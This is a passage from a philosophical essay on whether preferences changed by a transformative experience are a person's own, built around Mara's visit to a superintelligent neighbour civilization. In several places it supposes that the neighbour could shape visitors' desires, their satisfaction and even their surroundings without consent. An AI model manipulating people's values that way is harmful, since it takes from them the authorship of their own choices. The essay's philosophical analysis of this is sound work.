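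The process might also drive her mad. We can't solve this problem just by stipulating that she stays sane, because anyone enough like Mara to speak for her might go mad too.

Another of Sobel's objections also applies to ordinary visits. The informed self, who has known a far better existence, might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead. She would be like someone who can see her life after a brain injury only in terms of what she has lost. Because her verdict would depend on the contrast between the two lives, it might badly underrate the ordinary one. Some of the fall in Mara's score for home, from 6 to 3, could be due to the same sort of contrast, since her parents and her council seat are no worse than they were in spring.

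The verdict may also depend on the age at which Mara is informed. She would start from different outlooks at twenty, forty and sixty, so her fully informed selves might disagree. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and trade, as in a parliament. This gives a single answer and needs no amnesia, but no member will have lived every life, so each may misjudge the lives of the others.

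These problems affect proposals for AI as well as philosophers' definitions of well-being. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under certain idealised conditions and use the answer as its starting point. The neighbour might claim to have done this for Mara and tell her that a fully informed version of her wants to join. Even if she trusted the neighbour's honesty, she would need to ask which version of her it had simulated, what that version had experienced and in what order.

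I think the best reply on behalf of the theory is in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which argues that Sobel's objection works only if the judge must never err. If we allow mistakes, a judge with imperfect memory and a few biases may still be useful. This reply preserves informed judgement as evidence about what is good for a person, but it doesn't show that such a judgement *settles* what is good for her, as a full-information account requires.

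### Why the two Maras might still disagree

Even if each Mara knew everything, they might disagree. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching job in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses.

Telling someone that he will lose a want can lead him to drop it now, if the want depends on its own survival. A bachelor may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was, so he will drop the want if he learns that he wouldn't. Ideals usually don't depend on their own survival. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. Mara's interest in blight research may be like the bachelor's want. Her belief that people ought to govern themselves is more like Bykvist's honesty, and hearing that she will lose it may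 make her more determined to stay at home.

Bykvist's own solution is to compare how much a person would favour each life if she were living it. Her view of either life from within the other doesn't count. In Mara's case, this means comparing her 6 for staying, from before the visit, with her 9 for joining, from after it. Joining wins only if both scores are on the same scale, but the two rows of her table have no common unit. We could compare the lives without one if she would like one life and detest the other, but she would like both.

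By Bykvist's method, the visit could also leave Mara worse off. Suppose she goes, comes to prefer the neighbour's life and then returns home anyway for her parents' sake. She will then be living a life she scores at 3, instead of one she would have scored at 6 had she never gone.

### How much a month can tell her

This assumes that Mara is acquainted with both lives. She has lived at home for decades, through the winters and the quarrels on the council, but has spent only a month with the neighbour. Everything there was new, she had no duties, and her hosts had good reason to show her what was most impressive. She hasn't yet been bored there, lost a friend, or failed at anything that mattered.

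Her 9 for joining may therefore reflect only how good it is to visit. If an ordinary year there would be worth only 2 by her *new* preferences, she would be better off at home, which is now worth 3 to her. The month would have misled her even though everything she saw was real. First impressions could also lead her to rate joining too low, for example if the neighbour's greatest pleasures take years to learn.

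Mara would get a better sample from a longer visit at a time she chose, and from talking to people who joined ten years ago, especially any who later came home. But a longer visit is also likely to change her more. After a month she may not know the neighbour well enough to judge it, and after ten years she may no longer be able to judge home as she once could. There may be no point in between when she knows the new life well and can still fully appreciate the old one.

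### Judging posthuman lives

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) takes the need for experience much further. He defines "posthumans" as descendants of humanity, which can include AI, that technical change has enabled to function and reproduce outside the human network of people, institutions and machines. He thinks that people whose technology might produce such beings have a duty to consider whether this would be good or bad. But they may be unable to, because posthuman lives could be so unlike their own. He calls this the posthuman impasse.

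Roden's solution starts from the idea that what posthumans are like will emerge only as the process unfolds, so nobody can work it out beforehand. Once posthumans exist, though, he thinks humans might learn to understand them, perhaps with the help of intermediaries who can think in both ways. He therefore argues that if people have an interest in evaluating posthuman life, they also have an interest in producing posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves, where this would help them understand it.

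The obvious objection is that this could go terribly wrong, so people should hold back until someone shows that it is safe. Roden replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A more reasonable rule would require some evidence of danger before forbidding a technology, but he says that evidence won't be available until the technology is nearly ready. Similarly, nineteenth-century forecasters could hardly have predicted the effects of modern computing from the abstract logic of Frege and Boole.

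I don't think Roden's argument does much to justify making posthumans. People have an interest in knowing whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous, but that isn't much of a reason to eat it. Roden shows at most that we would gain something by finding out, and that gain has to be weighed against the risk of an irreversible disaster.

Roden's argument does give some support to exposure in Mara's world, where the neighbour already exists. The human domain can learn a good deal by studying the neighbour's citizens, without creating anyone or requiring anyone to join, and a closed border would prevent this. Roden also notes that once people have seen something new emerge, they can predict similar cases. The thousandth visitor can therefore know much more than the first about what usually happens to visitors.

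The same argument makes consent harder for anyone who would become posthuman by joining. If nobody can evaluate a posthuman life in advance, she can't evaluate it when she agrees to it. She could still agree to gamble, as volunteers in drug trials do, but only if she understood that it was a gamble. The human domain's interest in learning the result wouldn't entitle it or the neighbour to make that choice for her.

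Mara might also be unable to say whether the change had been good for her if she no longer had a lasting sense of self. Roden discusses the possibility that some posthumans would have experiences but no such sense, and so couldn't experience their lives as going better or worse for them.

### What experience can correct

Experience alone can't make someone an authority on how to live. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky observed that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea. That version would know what heroin is like far better than he does, but he still wouldn't want an AI to give him heroin because that version recommended it.

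But we often don't need an authority. A reader of Gwern's post imagined Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being attacked by angry baboons. We can see that Alice had the better day without an ideal adviser. People with experience are also plainly worth asking about many smaller questions. Sobel mentions asking locals which restaurants are good. We assume only that they have eaten there and that our tastes are probably similar, not that they know what matters in life.

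We can use Shemmer's condition on advice to sort the later Mara's opinions by asking whether she could justify each one to the earlier Mara, or to someone the earlier Mara had good reason to trust. Suppose she reports that the newcomers have close friends, that the 130-year-old cellist isn't frail and that the work is harder than it looks. The earlier Mara would have wanted to know this, and should change her mind if she had believed otherwise. Suppose the later Mara also says that sitting on the town council is a waste of an evening. Her month away may have taught her something about councils, such as how little they achieve, but if it only made her stop caring about them, the earlier Mara has no reason to defer to her.

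## Transformative experience and the authority of earlier and later selves

Suppose Mara reads everything she can find about the neighbour before her visit and questions a hundred people who have moved there. The philosopher L. A. Paul would say she still doesn't know the most important thing, which is what living there would be like for her. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* makes the same claim about emigrating, joining the army and having a first child.

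An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like to have it, and she couldn't have learned this any other way. Philosophers usually illustrate this with Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who has studied colour from inside a black-and-white room and learns something new when she first sees red. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences or her sense of who she is. An experience can be epistemically transformative without being personally transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a first taste of vegemite, which teaches people what it tastes like without changing their core preferences. A transformative experience in the strict sense is both. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019) explains that learning what the experience is like leads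 to the change in what the person cares about.

Mara's month seems to have done both, and joining might transform her again.

### The chance to become a vampire

The best-known example in Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires are immortal, fast and strong, and they drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already converted, and they praise the life enthusiastically. In Paul's later précis, a friend who has converted explains that you have to become a vampire to understand the value of being one. Paul also wonders how far to trust such witnesses, since the bite may have twisted their desires.

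The standard theory of rational choice weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. When someone offers you a bet, you don't know whether you will win, but you know what winning is worth to you. If you are offered the chance to become a vampire, you may know exactly what will happen if you accept, but Paul thinks you can't say what it is worth to you, so you can't complete the calculation. Even if you could supply a number, you would have to decide whether it should reflect your present values or the values you would have as a vampire.

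According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Paul accepts that statistics about other people could make it rational to convert. She objects that such a choice wouldn't be authentic, because people want to make decisions like this by imagining the life and seeing for themselves whether they want it. Authenticity here describes how a person chooses, which isn't quite the same as having a preference that is one's own.

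Mara may not know whether she would value life with the neighbour, but she can know whether she wants to find out, and Paul proposes that she decide on that basis. *Choosing to be changed* quotes Paul as saying that you choose the experience "for the sake of discovery itself". It would be equally rational to stay at home because you would rather not find out. If Mara went to discover who she would become, it is harder to complain that she never agreed to be changed, because she agreed to a change she couldn't predict.

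But Mara would also discover who she would become if she went to war or entered a monastery, and the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Paul's proposal gives us no way to value one such discovery above another. *Choosing to be changed* suggests looking instead at what a person is already committed to. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of working in a Syrian hospital. She can't imagine what that would be like, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go however it feels. Mara has a similar reason to visit a civilization that may know how to cure crop blight. *Choosing to be changed* also argues that curiosity about oneself is a poor basis for decisions that affect other people, such as whether to have a child. This objection may apply to Mara too, since her choice affects her parents.

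### What other people can tell her

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know about a transformative experience before we have it. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) writes that having a child felt much as she had imagined. She had a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby, whom she loved too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may already have had the relevant transformative experience through these relationships. This is possible, but it makes Paul's claim harder to test, because Paul can say that parenthood wasn't transformative for anyone who turns out to have known what it would be like.

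Harman also argues that we can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Suppose everyone who opens a certain box reports an amazing new experience, and they all seem to live more fulfilling lives afterwards. You would have good reason to open it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, describe a similar "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Thousands of customers have entered it, and every one of them has greatly valued the experience. They also point out that people who have never been tortured can still judge that they should avoid it. When reports are mixed, we can use the proportions. If half of those who try durian fruit like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer should think she has an even chance of liking it.

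Dougherty and colleagues also worry that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. A first date might lead to parenthood, so if we couldn't put any value on parenthood, we couldn't calculate the value of accepting the date. The same problem would arise for nearly every other decision, since nearly all of them have some chance of leading to an experience we have never had.

Mara's evidence is more like the durian than the closet, since 700 of the thousand earlier visitors joined the neighbour and 300 came home. The philosopher Sarah Moss would ask whether Mara knows that she is typical enough of these visitors to infer a 70% chance of wanting to join. If only 20% of visitors with close ties to their parents joined, the 70% figure doesn't apply to Mara, and she may not know which of her traits affect her chance of joining.

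The mere possibility that Mara would react differently from everyone else isn't a reason to ignore what happened to them. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, observes that someone who has never met a shark might, for all she knows, be the rare person who would find being mauled ecstatic. Nobody takes this possibility seriously when deciding whether to avoid sharks. If Mara has specific evidence that people like her react differently, though, she should use it.

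Paul thinks these replies miss the point, because they show only that Mara could choose a life because other people value it, not that she could grasp for herself what it would be worth to her. But this requirement is so strict that it may undermine Paul's own argument. If a woman who has always longed for a child reads surveys suggesting that parents are less happy, Paul thinks the standard theory would have her follow the surveys and give up an authentic preference. But if a preference is authentic only when it comes from accurately imagining the outcome, and nobody can accurately imagine parenthood beforehand, then her longing was never authentic, and she would give up no authentic preference by following the surveys.

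Friedman makes the related objection that acting on one's deepest desires seems authentic enough, whether or not one can picture the result, and that decision theory doesn't forbid it. In Friedman's view, the conflict arises because Paul adds requirements about how people should form their preferences. It isn't clear that ordinary people share those requirements. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics cites an empirical study by Reuter and Messerli, who found that what an experience would feel like plays only a minor role in people's decisions.

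Paul's standard doesn't support Mara's spring preference over her autumn one. In spring she ranked home above life with the neighbour, but she could properly imagine only life at home. By that standard, her preference for staying was no more authentic than a preference for joining would have been.

### Giving each self a weight

Suppose testimony solves the first problem, and Mara knows in spring that she would come to score life with the neighbour at 9. She must still decide whether to use her present values or her future ones. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes using both. He wrote the book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. To decide what to do, he gives each self a weight and adds up their weighted values.

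Let w be the weight of the later Mara, between 0 and 1, so that the earlier Mara gets 1 − w. If she joins, the earlier Mara scores that life at 2 and the later Mara scores it at 9:

joining = 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

If Mara never goes, her later self never exists, so staying scores 6 on the only values she ever has. Joining is therefore better when 2 + 7w > 6, that is, when w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. If both selves count equally, joining scores 5.5, so she should stay at home.

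The answer changes once she has made the visit. The later Mara now exists whether she joins or stays, and she scores staying at only 3. Staying is therefore worth 6(1 − w) + 3w = 6 − 3w, and joining is better if w is greater than 0.4. With equal weights, Mara should refuse a visit that she knows will lead her to join. But if she goes anyway, she should then join, since joining still scores 5.5 and staying has dropped to 4.5. The visit makes joining the right choice partly by creating a Mara who wants to join, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries that the neighbour has interfered with her.

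The result now depends on the weights, and one option is to weight each self in proportion to how long she lasts. Suppose Mara is 35 at the time of the visit, would live to 80 either way, and has had her spring values since birth. The later Mara would have 45 of the 80 years, so w is 0.5625 and joining scores just under 6. But if the neighbour can keep her alive until she is 200, the later Mara has 165 of the 200 years, so w is 0.825 and joining scores almost 7.8. With weights set this way, the neighbour could outweigh almost any earlier self's preferences by offering a long enough life.

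Pettigrew's method also allows for uncertainty about what Mara will come to value. Suppose she has to commit in spring, and 70% of newcomers come to score the life at 9 while 30% still score it at 2. The later Mara's expected score is then 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, and joining is the better choice only if that score has a weight above about 0.82.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections from Paul. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. If Mara studies statistics about newcomers and then gives the later Mara a vote, she is doing roughly what a conscientious official would do in deciding where to house a stranger. Paul thinks that a person making a decision about her own life should be able to identify with the self she will become, and that a transformative experience prevents this. People who save for retirement also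 rely on statistics about strangers, and nobody thinks this makes their savings plans inauthentic. This answers Paul only in part, because most savers expect to go on caring about roughly the same things.

Paul's second objection is that the calculation compares values across selves, and the two rows of Mara's table have no common unit. If the later Mara's units are half the size of the earlier Mara's, the later Mara's 9 is only 4.5 in the earlier Mara's units. Joining would then score 2 + 2.5w, which is less than 6 even if the later Mara gets all the weight. Pettigrew tries to put both selves' values on one scale by finding a difference in value that is the same size for both. For example, if relief from the same toothache matters equally to both Maras, we could use it as a common unit. But the visit has changed so much that it is hard to find something we can be sure matters equally to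 both. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects, more technically, that the model averages different utility functions where such an average is mathematically ill defined.

When someone has dementia, families and doctors have to choose between the patient's earlier and later selves. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul discusses Mrs Black, who at first doesn't want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her friends and family. Later she can't recognise them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul denies that any higher-order preference would resolve the conflict, or that any fact about what Mrs Black prefers holds across both periods. Her family therefore can't simply rely on the instructions she wrote beforehand, and they shouldn't blame themselves if they can't reconcile her two wishes.

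Mara's selves may have more in common. Perhaps both think she should keep her promises, and in spring she promised her parents she would look after them when they were old. This wouldn't show which life is better, but it would give both selves a reason against joining that neither could dismiss as the other's prejudice.

### Being glad afterwards

The later Mara is glad that she went, and the neighbour might offer this as proof that the visit was good for her. People often reason in a similar way about themselves. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked on the paper, and concluded that she should. This seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old could argue that she should have a baby now because she will love the child and be glad she had it.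 That is clearly bad reasoning, even though her prediction is probably true.

Harman argues that it is reasonable for the young mother to be glad that her child exists, even if she admits that her life would have gone better had she waited. Her gladness is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and at fourteen she has no such child to love. Harman therefore rejects the principle that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change between now and then. But reasonable preferences can change as a person changes and comes to love different people.

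Harman's more controversial example is of parents who decide against treating their baby's deafness. They may later be glad of their choice, because they love the adult their child has become. Harman thinks they should still have chosen the treatment, because she thinks deafness makes a life worse. Many disability advocates think it only makes a life different. The case of the young mother is enough to refute the principle, so Harman's argument doesn't depend on who is right about deafness.

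If Mara stayed at home, she might be glad of that as well. People should not always choose the option they would be gladder of, which in Mara's case seems to be joining, at 9, rather than staying, at 6. In Harman's counterexample, a woman with four children is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would love it so much that she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she didn't, she would be mildly glad to have been prudent. She would be gladder to have had the child, but she still shouldn't have it. The example is also a problem for Bykvist's suggestion that we compare how much a person would favour each life while living it.

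Being glad afterwards is still some evidence that a choice was right. Harman was right to work on her paper because her later gladness would reflect what was already true, that finishing the paper mattered more than the film. So we should ask the later Mara why she is glad. Reasons that the earlier Mara would also have accepted count in favour of the visit. But if she says that she can't imagine life without the people she has met, or that she no longer identifies with the woman who sat on the council, Harman would give her gladness little weight as evidence that she should have gone. Harman's argument doesn't show whether the neighbour's life is better. It assumes that we can judge this apart from the person's later gladness, and that is what people in the human domain would disagree about.

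Governments face the same problem when they nudge people, steering them towards an option while leaving the others open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew (2022) explains, Paul and Sunstein later worried that if a nudge leads to a transformative experience, the person may approve of the nudge only because the experience changed her values. Pettigrew proposes replacing this test with one based on his weighted sum, so that the earlier self's values also count.

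The young Russian in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the reverse case, because he tries to give his earlier self all the authority. He is a socialist who will one day inherit a fortune in land from his aristocratic relatives, and he fears that wealth will change him. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, the middle-aged man asks her to revoke it. He may be sincere, and glad to have outgrown his youthful opinions, but his wife may still feel that she would be betraying the young man who made her promise not to.

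The young man may still have been wrong. Declaring his older self a different person didn't make him one. The older man might also have learned something, for instance that the peasants would rather have schools than land. Like later gladness, earlier commitment can't settle the matter by itself, since a fanatic could bind his future self as firmly as a man with admirable ideals could.

Whether the older man is a different person may have no yes-or-no answer. Parfit (1973) argues that the psychological connections within a person's life, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, come in degrees. Mara remembers the spring and still has most of her character, so it would be strange to say that she has been replaced. Our opinions about this may also be biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which people thought that changes to someone's moral traits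 and personality mattered most to who that person is, and saw bad or unwanted changes as more drastic than good ones. Someone on Mara's council who dislikes the neighbour may therefore say that the old Mara is gone, while someone who admires it may say that she has grown up.

### Changing slowly

The would-be vampire must choose in a moment, but people usually acquire new values over years. Callard describes this as *aspiration*. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, so she has only a dim and indirect idea of its value. Callard argues that this idea can still give her a reason to start studying wine. She calls this a *proleptic* reason, meaning a provisional one that looks ahead to something the person doesn't yet fully grasp. As the student practises, her idea of what she is aiming at gets better. Callard thinks that even parenthood is less sudden than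 Paul suggests, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it before they have a child.

If Mara had read about the neighbour's music since childhood, suspected that she was missing something and spent years learning to hear it, the change in her would be largely her own work. A visitor who came for the cheap accommodation might wake up after a month wanting the same music without ever having tried to acquire that preference. The contrast isn't always so clear, because Mara's first suspicion may have come from the neighbour, and a good enough teacher could arrange every lesson so that she always thought the next step was her own idea.

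Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about these "big decisions" before Paul did, doubted that people could make them rationally, because such a decision changes the values they would use to make it. But she thought people could still act *reasonably* by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way back. For example, a couple might live together before they marry. By the same reasoning, Mara should spend a weekend with the neighbour before a month, and should keep her house and her council seat until she is sure.

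This advice is sensible, but it protects Mara less than it seems to. Paul points out that people can sometimes undo an action without undoing its effects on them, and coming home wouldn't give Mara back her old preferences. Gradual change may also be harder to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. Smiling at someone, having coffee and having dinner each change very little, but after some decades the person has a life she could never have imagined. If each visit makes Mara care 5% less about home, she will care about half as much after fourteen visits, perhaps without ever facing a decision that seemed important. To benefit from going slowly, she would have to compare her preferences now and then with the ones she started with, perhaps by rereading a letter she wrote before the first visit.

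### Whom the duty not to interfere binds

The change in Mara also matters for how other people should treat her. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks whether it is wrong to cause or try to prevent someone else's transformative experience. Farbod Akhlaghi starts from the value of making oneself and argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when other people autonomously choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. On this view, who Mara becomes isn't up to the friends who try to stop her from going, even if they know her well and mean well.

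This duty binds the human authorities most clearly. If Mara wants to cross the border to find out what she would become, and the council locks the gate, it interferes with the kind of choice Akhlaghi wants to protect. Censoring all news of the neighbour would be no better, since people can't choose to explore a way of life they have never heard of. The council could more easily defend a rule that visitors must first talk to some of the 300 people who came home, because this informs their choice but still leaves it to them.

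The duty seems to require less of the neighbour, at least when it only takes in visitors who ask to come, because it isn't stopping anyone from making herself. But suppose the neighbour projects scenes of its life into every home in the human domain, and people's values change as they watch. They never chose a transformative experience, so the neighbour can't claim to have respected their choice. If we have reason to leave people's self-making to them, we also have reason not to do it for them without asking. Visitors who thought they were only going on holiday may not have chosen a transformative experience either.

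Other people's interests may also limit the duty. If half the domain's doctors want to leave in the same month, the council may be justified in asking some of them to wait. Children raise a different difficulty. A two-year-old can't choose autonomously between joining the neighbour and staying at home, and either upbringing will shape the adult who later judges it.

Akhlaghi's duty also leaves open which self's choice we should respect. Suppose that before her visit Mara, like the young Russian, asks her sister not to let her join for at least two years, whatever she says when she comes back. In autumn she begs to join at once. Her sister must either interfere with the later Mara's choice by holding her to the agreement or ignore an earlier choice that was also about who Mara would become. A two-year delay seems a fair compromise, since the later Mara loses little if her new preference lasts,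 but a promise never to let her join would be much harder to defend.

### Warning people that their values may change

Doctors already face a version of this problem in psychedelic therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin with psychological support. Patients usually want relief from an illness such as depression, but the experience may also change their values. Ethicists have therefore proposed that therapists warn patients about this possibility before they consent.

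If Paul is right, a patient can't learn from the warning what it will be like to have the new values, but consent rarely requires that kind of knowledge. Someone can agree to her first operation without knowing what the pain will feel like, as long as she understands roughly how bad it may be. A patient can similarly agree to a known chance that she will come to care less about her career or more about religion. She may have a strong reason to take that chance if she is severely depressed and other treatments have failed. Mara was content in spring, so she would need a different reason.

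A warning would still weaken the argument that the neighbour interfered with Mara, because that argument assumed she couldn't foresee how the visit would change her. The neighbour could tell visitors beforehand that 70% of them will want to join and that many will care less about the people they leave behind. A therapist can't do much better than averages like these, but a superintelligent neighbour might be able to predict how a particular visitor will change. If it knows that Mara will come home caring half as much about her parents, it should tell her that before she decides whether to go.

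## What makes a desire a person's own

Mara would not want to join if she had never met the neighbour. If that alone meant the desire was not her own, the question would be largely settled. The economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek disagreed about how much it matters whether a want comes from outside the person.

### Wants that come from outside

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, rejected the idea that a rich society must keep producing more because people want more. He argued that businesses create many of these wants through advertising, and that one household's new car makes the neighbors want one too. If production creates the wants, satisfying them only fills a gap that production opened. Galbraith compared economists who overlook this to a man who raises money for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the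 beds full.

Galbraith thought a want could come from outside a person, and even have a frivolous or immoral origin, and still deserve satisfaction, as long as the process of satisfying it didn't also create it. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts, Galbraith would applaud the search for shirts, unless the man had cultivated the demons himself and each new shirt stirred them up further.

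Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that even these wants may be important. He thought that we are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, sometimes with the help of people who write it, but this doesn't make literature worthless.

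Both men have a point. Suppose only 50 of the 700 visitors who join the neighbour wanted to before they came. The neighbour can't defend its visits by saying they help 700 people get what they want, because the visits created the want in 650 of them. It needs another reason to think those 650 are better off, and Hayek shows there may be one. A smoker gets relief from a craving that cigarettes gave him, and perhaps not much else, but someone who learns to love Austen gets more than relief from a craving for Austen. Mara's want could be like the smoker's or like the Austen reader's.

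Hayek also conceded in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each is only one influence among many. Even if a consumer faced pressure from a single producer, he argued, the example of other people would soon outweigh it. His concession matters more here than it did then because the neighbour, unlike a cereal company, may be able to determine what a visitor wants. It could be far better than any advertiser at predicting what will move a particular visitor, and if it can shape what Mara wants, it can probably also shape what the people around her want.

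The origin of a want can therefore show that the want isn't independent evidence in favour of whatever created it. It can also give us reason to ask whether somebody chose what Mara would come to want. But it can't show that the want isn't hers, just as the origin of her love of home can't show that this love isn't hers.

### Endorsing a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at a person's attitude to her own desires. Mara can want to join, which is a first-order desire, and she can also have desires about that desire, such as wanting to be rid of it. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Frankfurt was writing about free will and that other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Pomona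 College's page on Frankfurt describes two people who lack free will. An unwilling addict acts on a desire for the drug when she wants a different desire to move her, and a *wanton* has no second-order volitions.

On Frankfurt's account, some changed preferences are not a person's own. Suppose Mara came home longing for the neighbour's effortless days, but hated the longing and wanted to act on her love of her work instead. If she joined anyway, she would be like the unwilling addict. But in our example Mara is happy to want what she wants, so her desire to join counts as her own, just as her desire to stay did in spring.

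It isn't obvious what endorsing a desire involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "identifying" with a desire might mean only admitting that one has it, which an addict can do. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strict, because a man's temper is still his own even if he is ashamed of it.

A more serious problem for Mara's case is that the visit may also have changed the standards by which she endorses her desires. Suppose that in spring she wanted loyalty to guide her more than curiosity, and the visit reversed this too. When we ask her in autumn whether she endorses her wish to join, she will judge it by standards she acquired on the visit. We could then ask whether she endorses those standards, but the visit may have influenced that judgement as well. The same doubt arises about the highest level of endorsement, however many levels we add.

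Frankfurt tried to stop this regress in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. He first appealed to a person's decisive commitments and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. Satisfaction does stop the regress, but a manipulator can produce it. If he changed only Mara's desire to join, she would be restless, so by this test the desire wouldn't be hers. But it would be hers if he also changed everything else in her that might make her resist it, because she would then be satisfied.

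Philosophers often make this objection with a pair of psychological twins. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes two people with the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while a neurologist implanted them in the other against her will. Mara's twin would be Nell, who never visited the neighbour. Somebody altered Nell's brain while she slept, and she woke with the mind Mara has in autumn. Nell endorses her wish to join as warmly as Mara does.

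If only a person's present state of mind matters, Nell's wish is as much her own as Mara's is. Weimer thinks Frankfurt accepted this. The position is consistent and has some support, since none of us chose the character we started with, but most people will find it hard to believe. Cyr describes someone who did something terrible after being brainwashed into thinking it was the best thing to do. His desires may fit together perfectly, but he doesn't seem to have acted freely.

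### Looking at how the desire arose

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, kept the requirement that a person identify with what motivates her, but added conditions on the process of identification, which he called *procedural independence*. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin as requiring that nothing make this process "in some way alien to the individual". Nell's wish to join fails this requirement because the alteration produced her endorsement along with her desire.

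For Mara, the answer depends on how her hosts ran the month. If they left her evenings free and answered awkward questions, she probably had room to make up her own mind. If they scheduled every day from breakfast until midnight and a cheerful guide never left her side, it is less clear that her endorsement was her own.

A desire seems to be a person's own if the influences that shaped it don't make it alien, but this test is circular unless "alien" means something other than "not the person's own". We can list some bad influences, such as hypnosis and sleep deprivation, but a superintelligent host might use methods that nobody has thought to list.

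Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. A possible example is someone who freely chooses a life in which other people make her decisions. Suppose that everyone who joins the neighbour ends up following a superintelligence's advice about work, friends and marriage, and that Mara chooses this after careful thought and without pressure. Some philosophers would deny that she is autonomous, because they also require *substantive independence*, which means that other people don't constrain her as she forms her desires and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this requirement makes autonomy less neutral between ways of life. A nun who took a vow of obedience would fail it, however thoughtfully she chose the vow. In Mara's case, the requirement also seems to count more against the life she would lead after joining than against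 her wish to lead it.

John Christman asked what a person would think of the process that gave her a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991, which come to roughly this:

1. The person didn't resist the desire as it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing.
2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
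3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Whether Mara meets the first condition depends on when she pays attention. Suppose that over 30 days her score for staying falls steadily from 6 to 3 while her score for joining rises steadily from 2 to 9. After t days, the scores are

staying = 6 − t/10

joining = 2 + 7t/30

They are equal on day 12, at 4.8. If Mara noticed on day 5 what was happening to her, she would still prefer home and might leave. If she noticed on day 25, she would be glad of it. Christman could require that she be willing to accept the process at every stage, but that would disqualify some changes we admire. For example, a racist might have quit his job in the first week if he had realised that his new workmates were going to change his views.

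On Christman's revised view, as Weimer reports it, a desire is autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how it really arose. This condition is easier to meet than approval, because the man who is ashamed of his temper may still feel that it is his own. *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* (Quante, 2012) traces Christman's theory back to Frankfurt and Dworkin, and explains that Christman added the historical part to deal with problems in Frankfurt's account.

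To apply this to Mara, we could give her an honest record of the month. It might say that her hosts chose the best season, picked the guides for their charm and predicted before she arrived that she would want to join. The want is hers if she still thinks of it as hers after reading the record, but not if she feels tricked. This resembles Colburn's test of whether she could understand the explanation for her preference and still keep it. It requires a good deal of self-knowledge, and Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, considers the worry that most citizens couldn't meet such a standard.

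Weimer doubts that the revised test can reliably tell the twins apart, because how a person reacts to her history depends on her present state of mind. Nell might be horrified to learn what happened to her. But whoever altered her brain could also have made her relaxed about brain alteration, and then she would pass.

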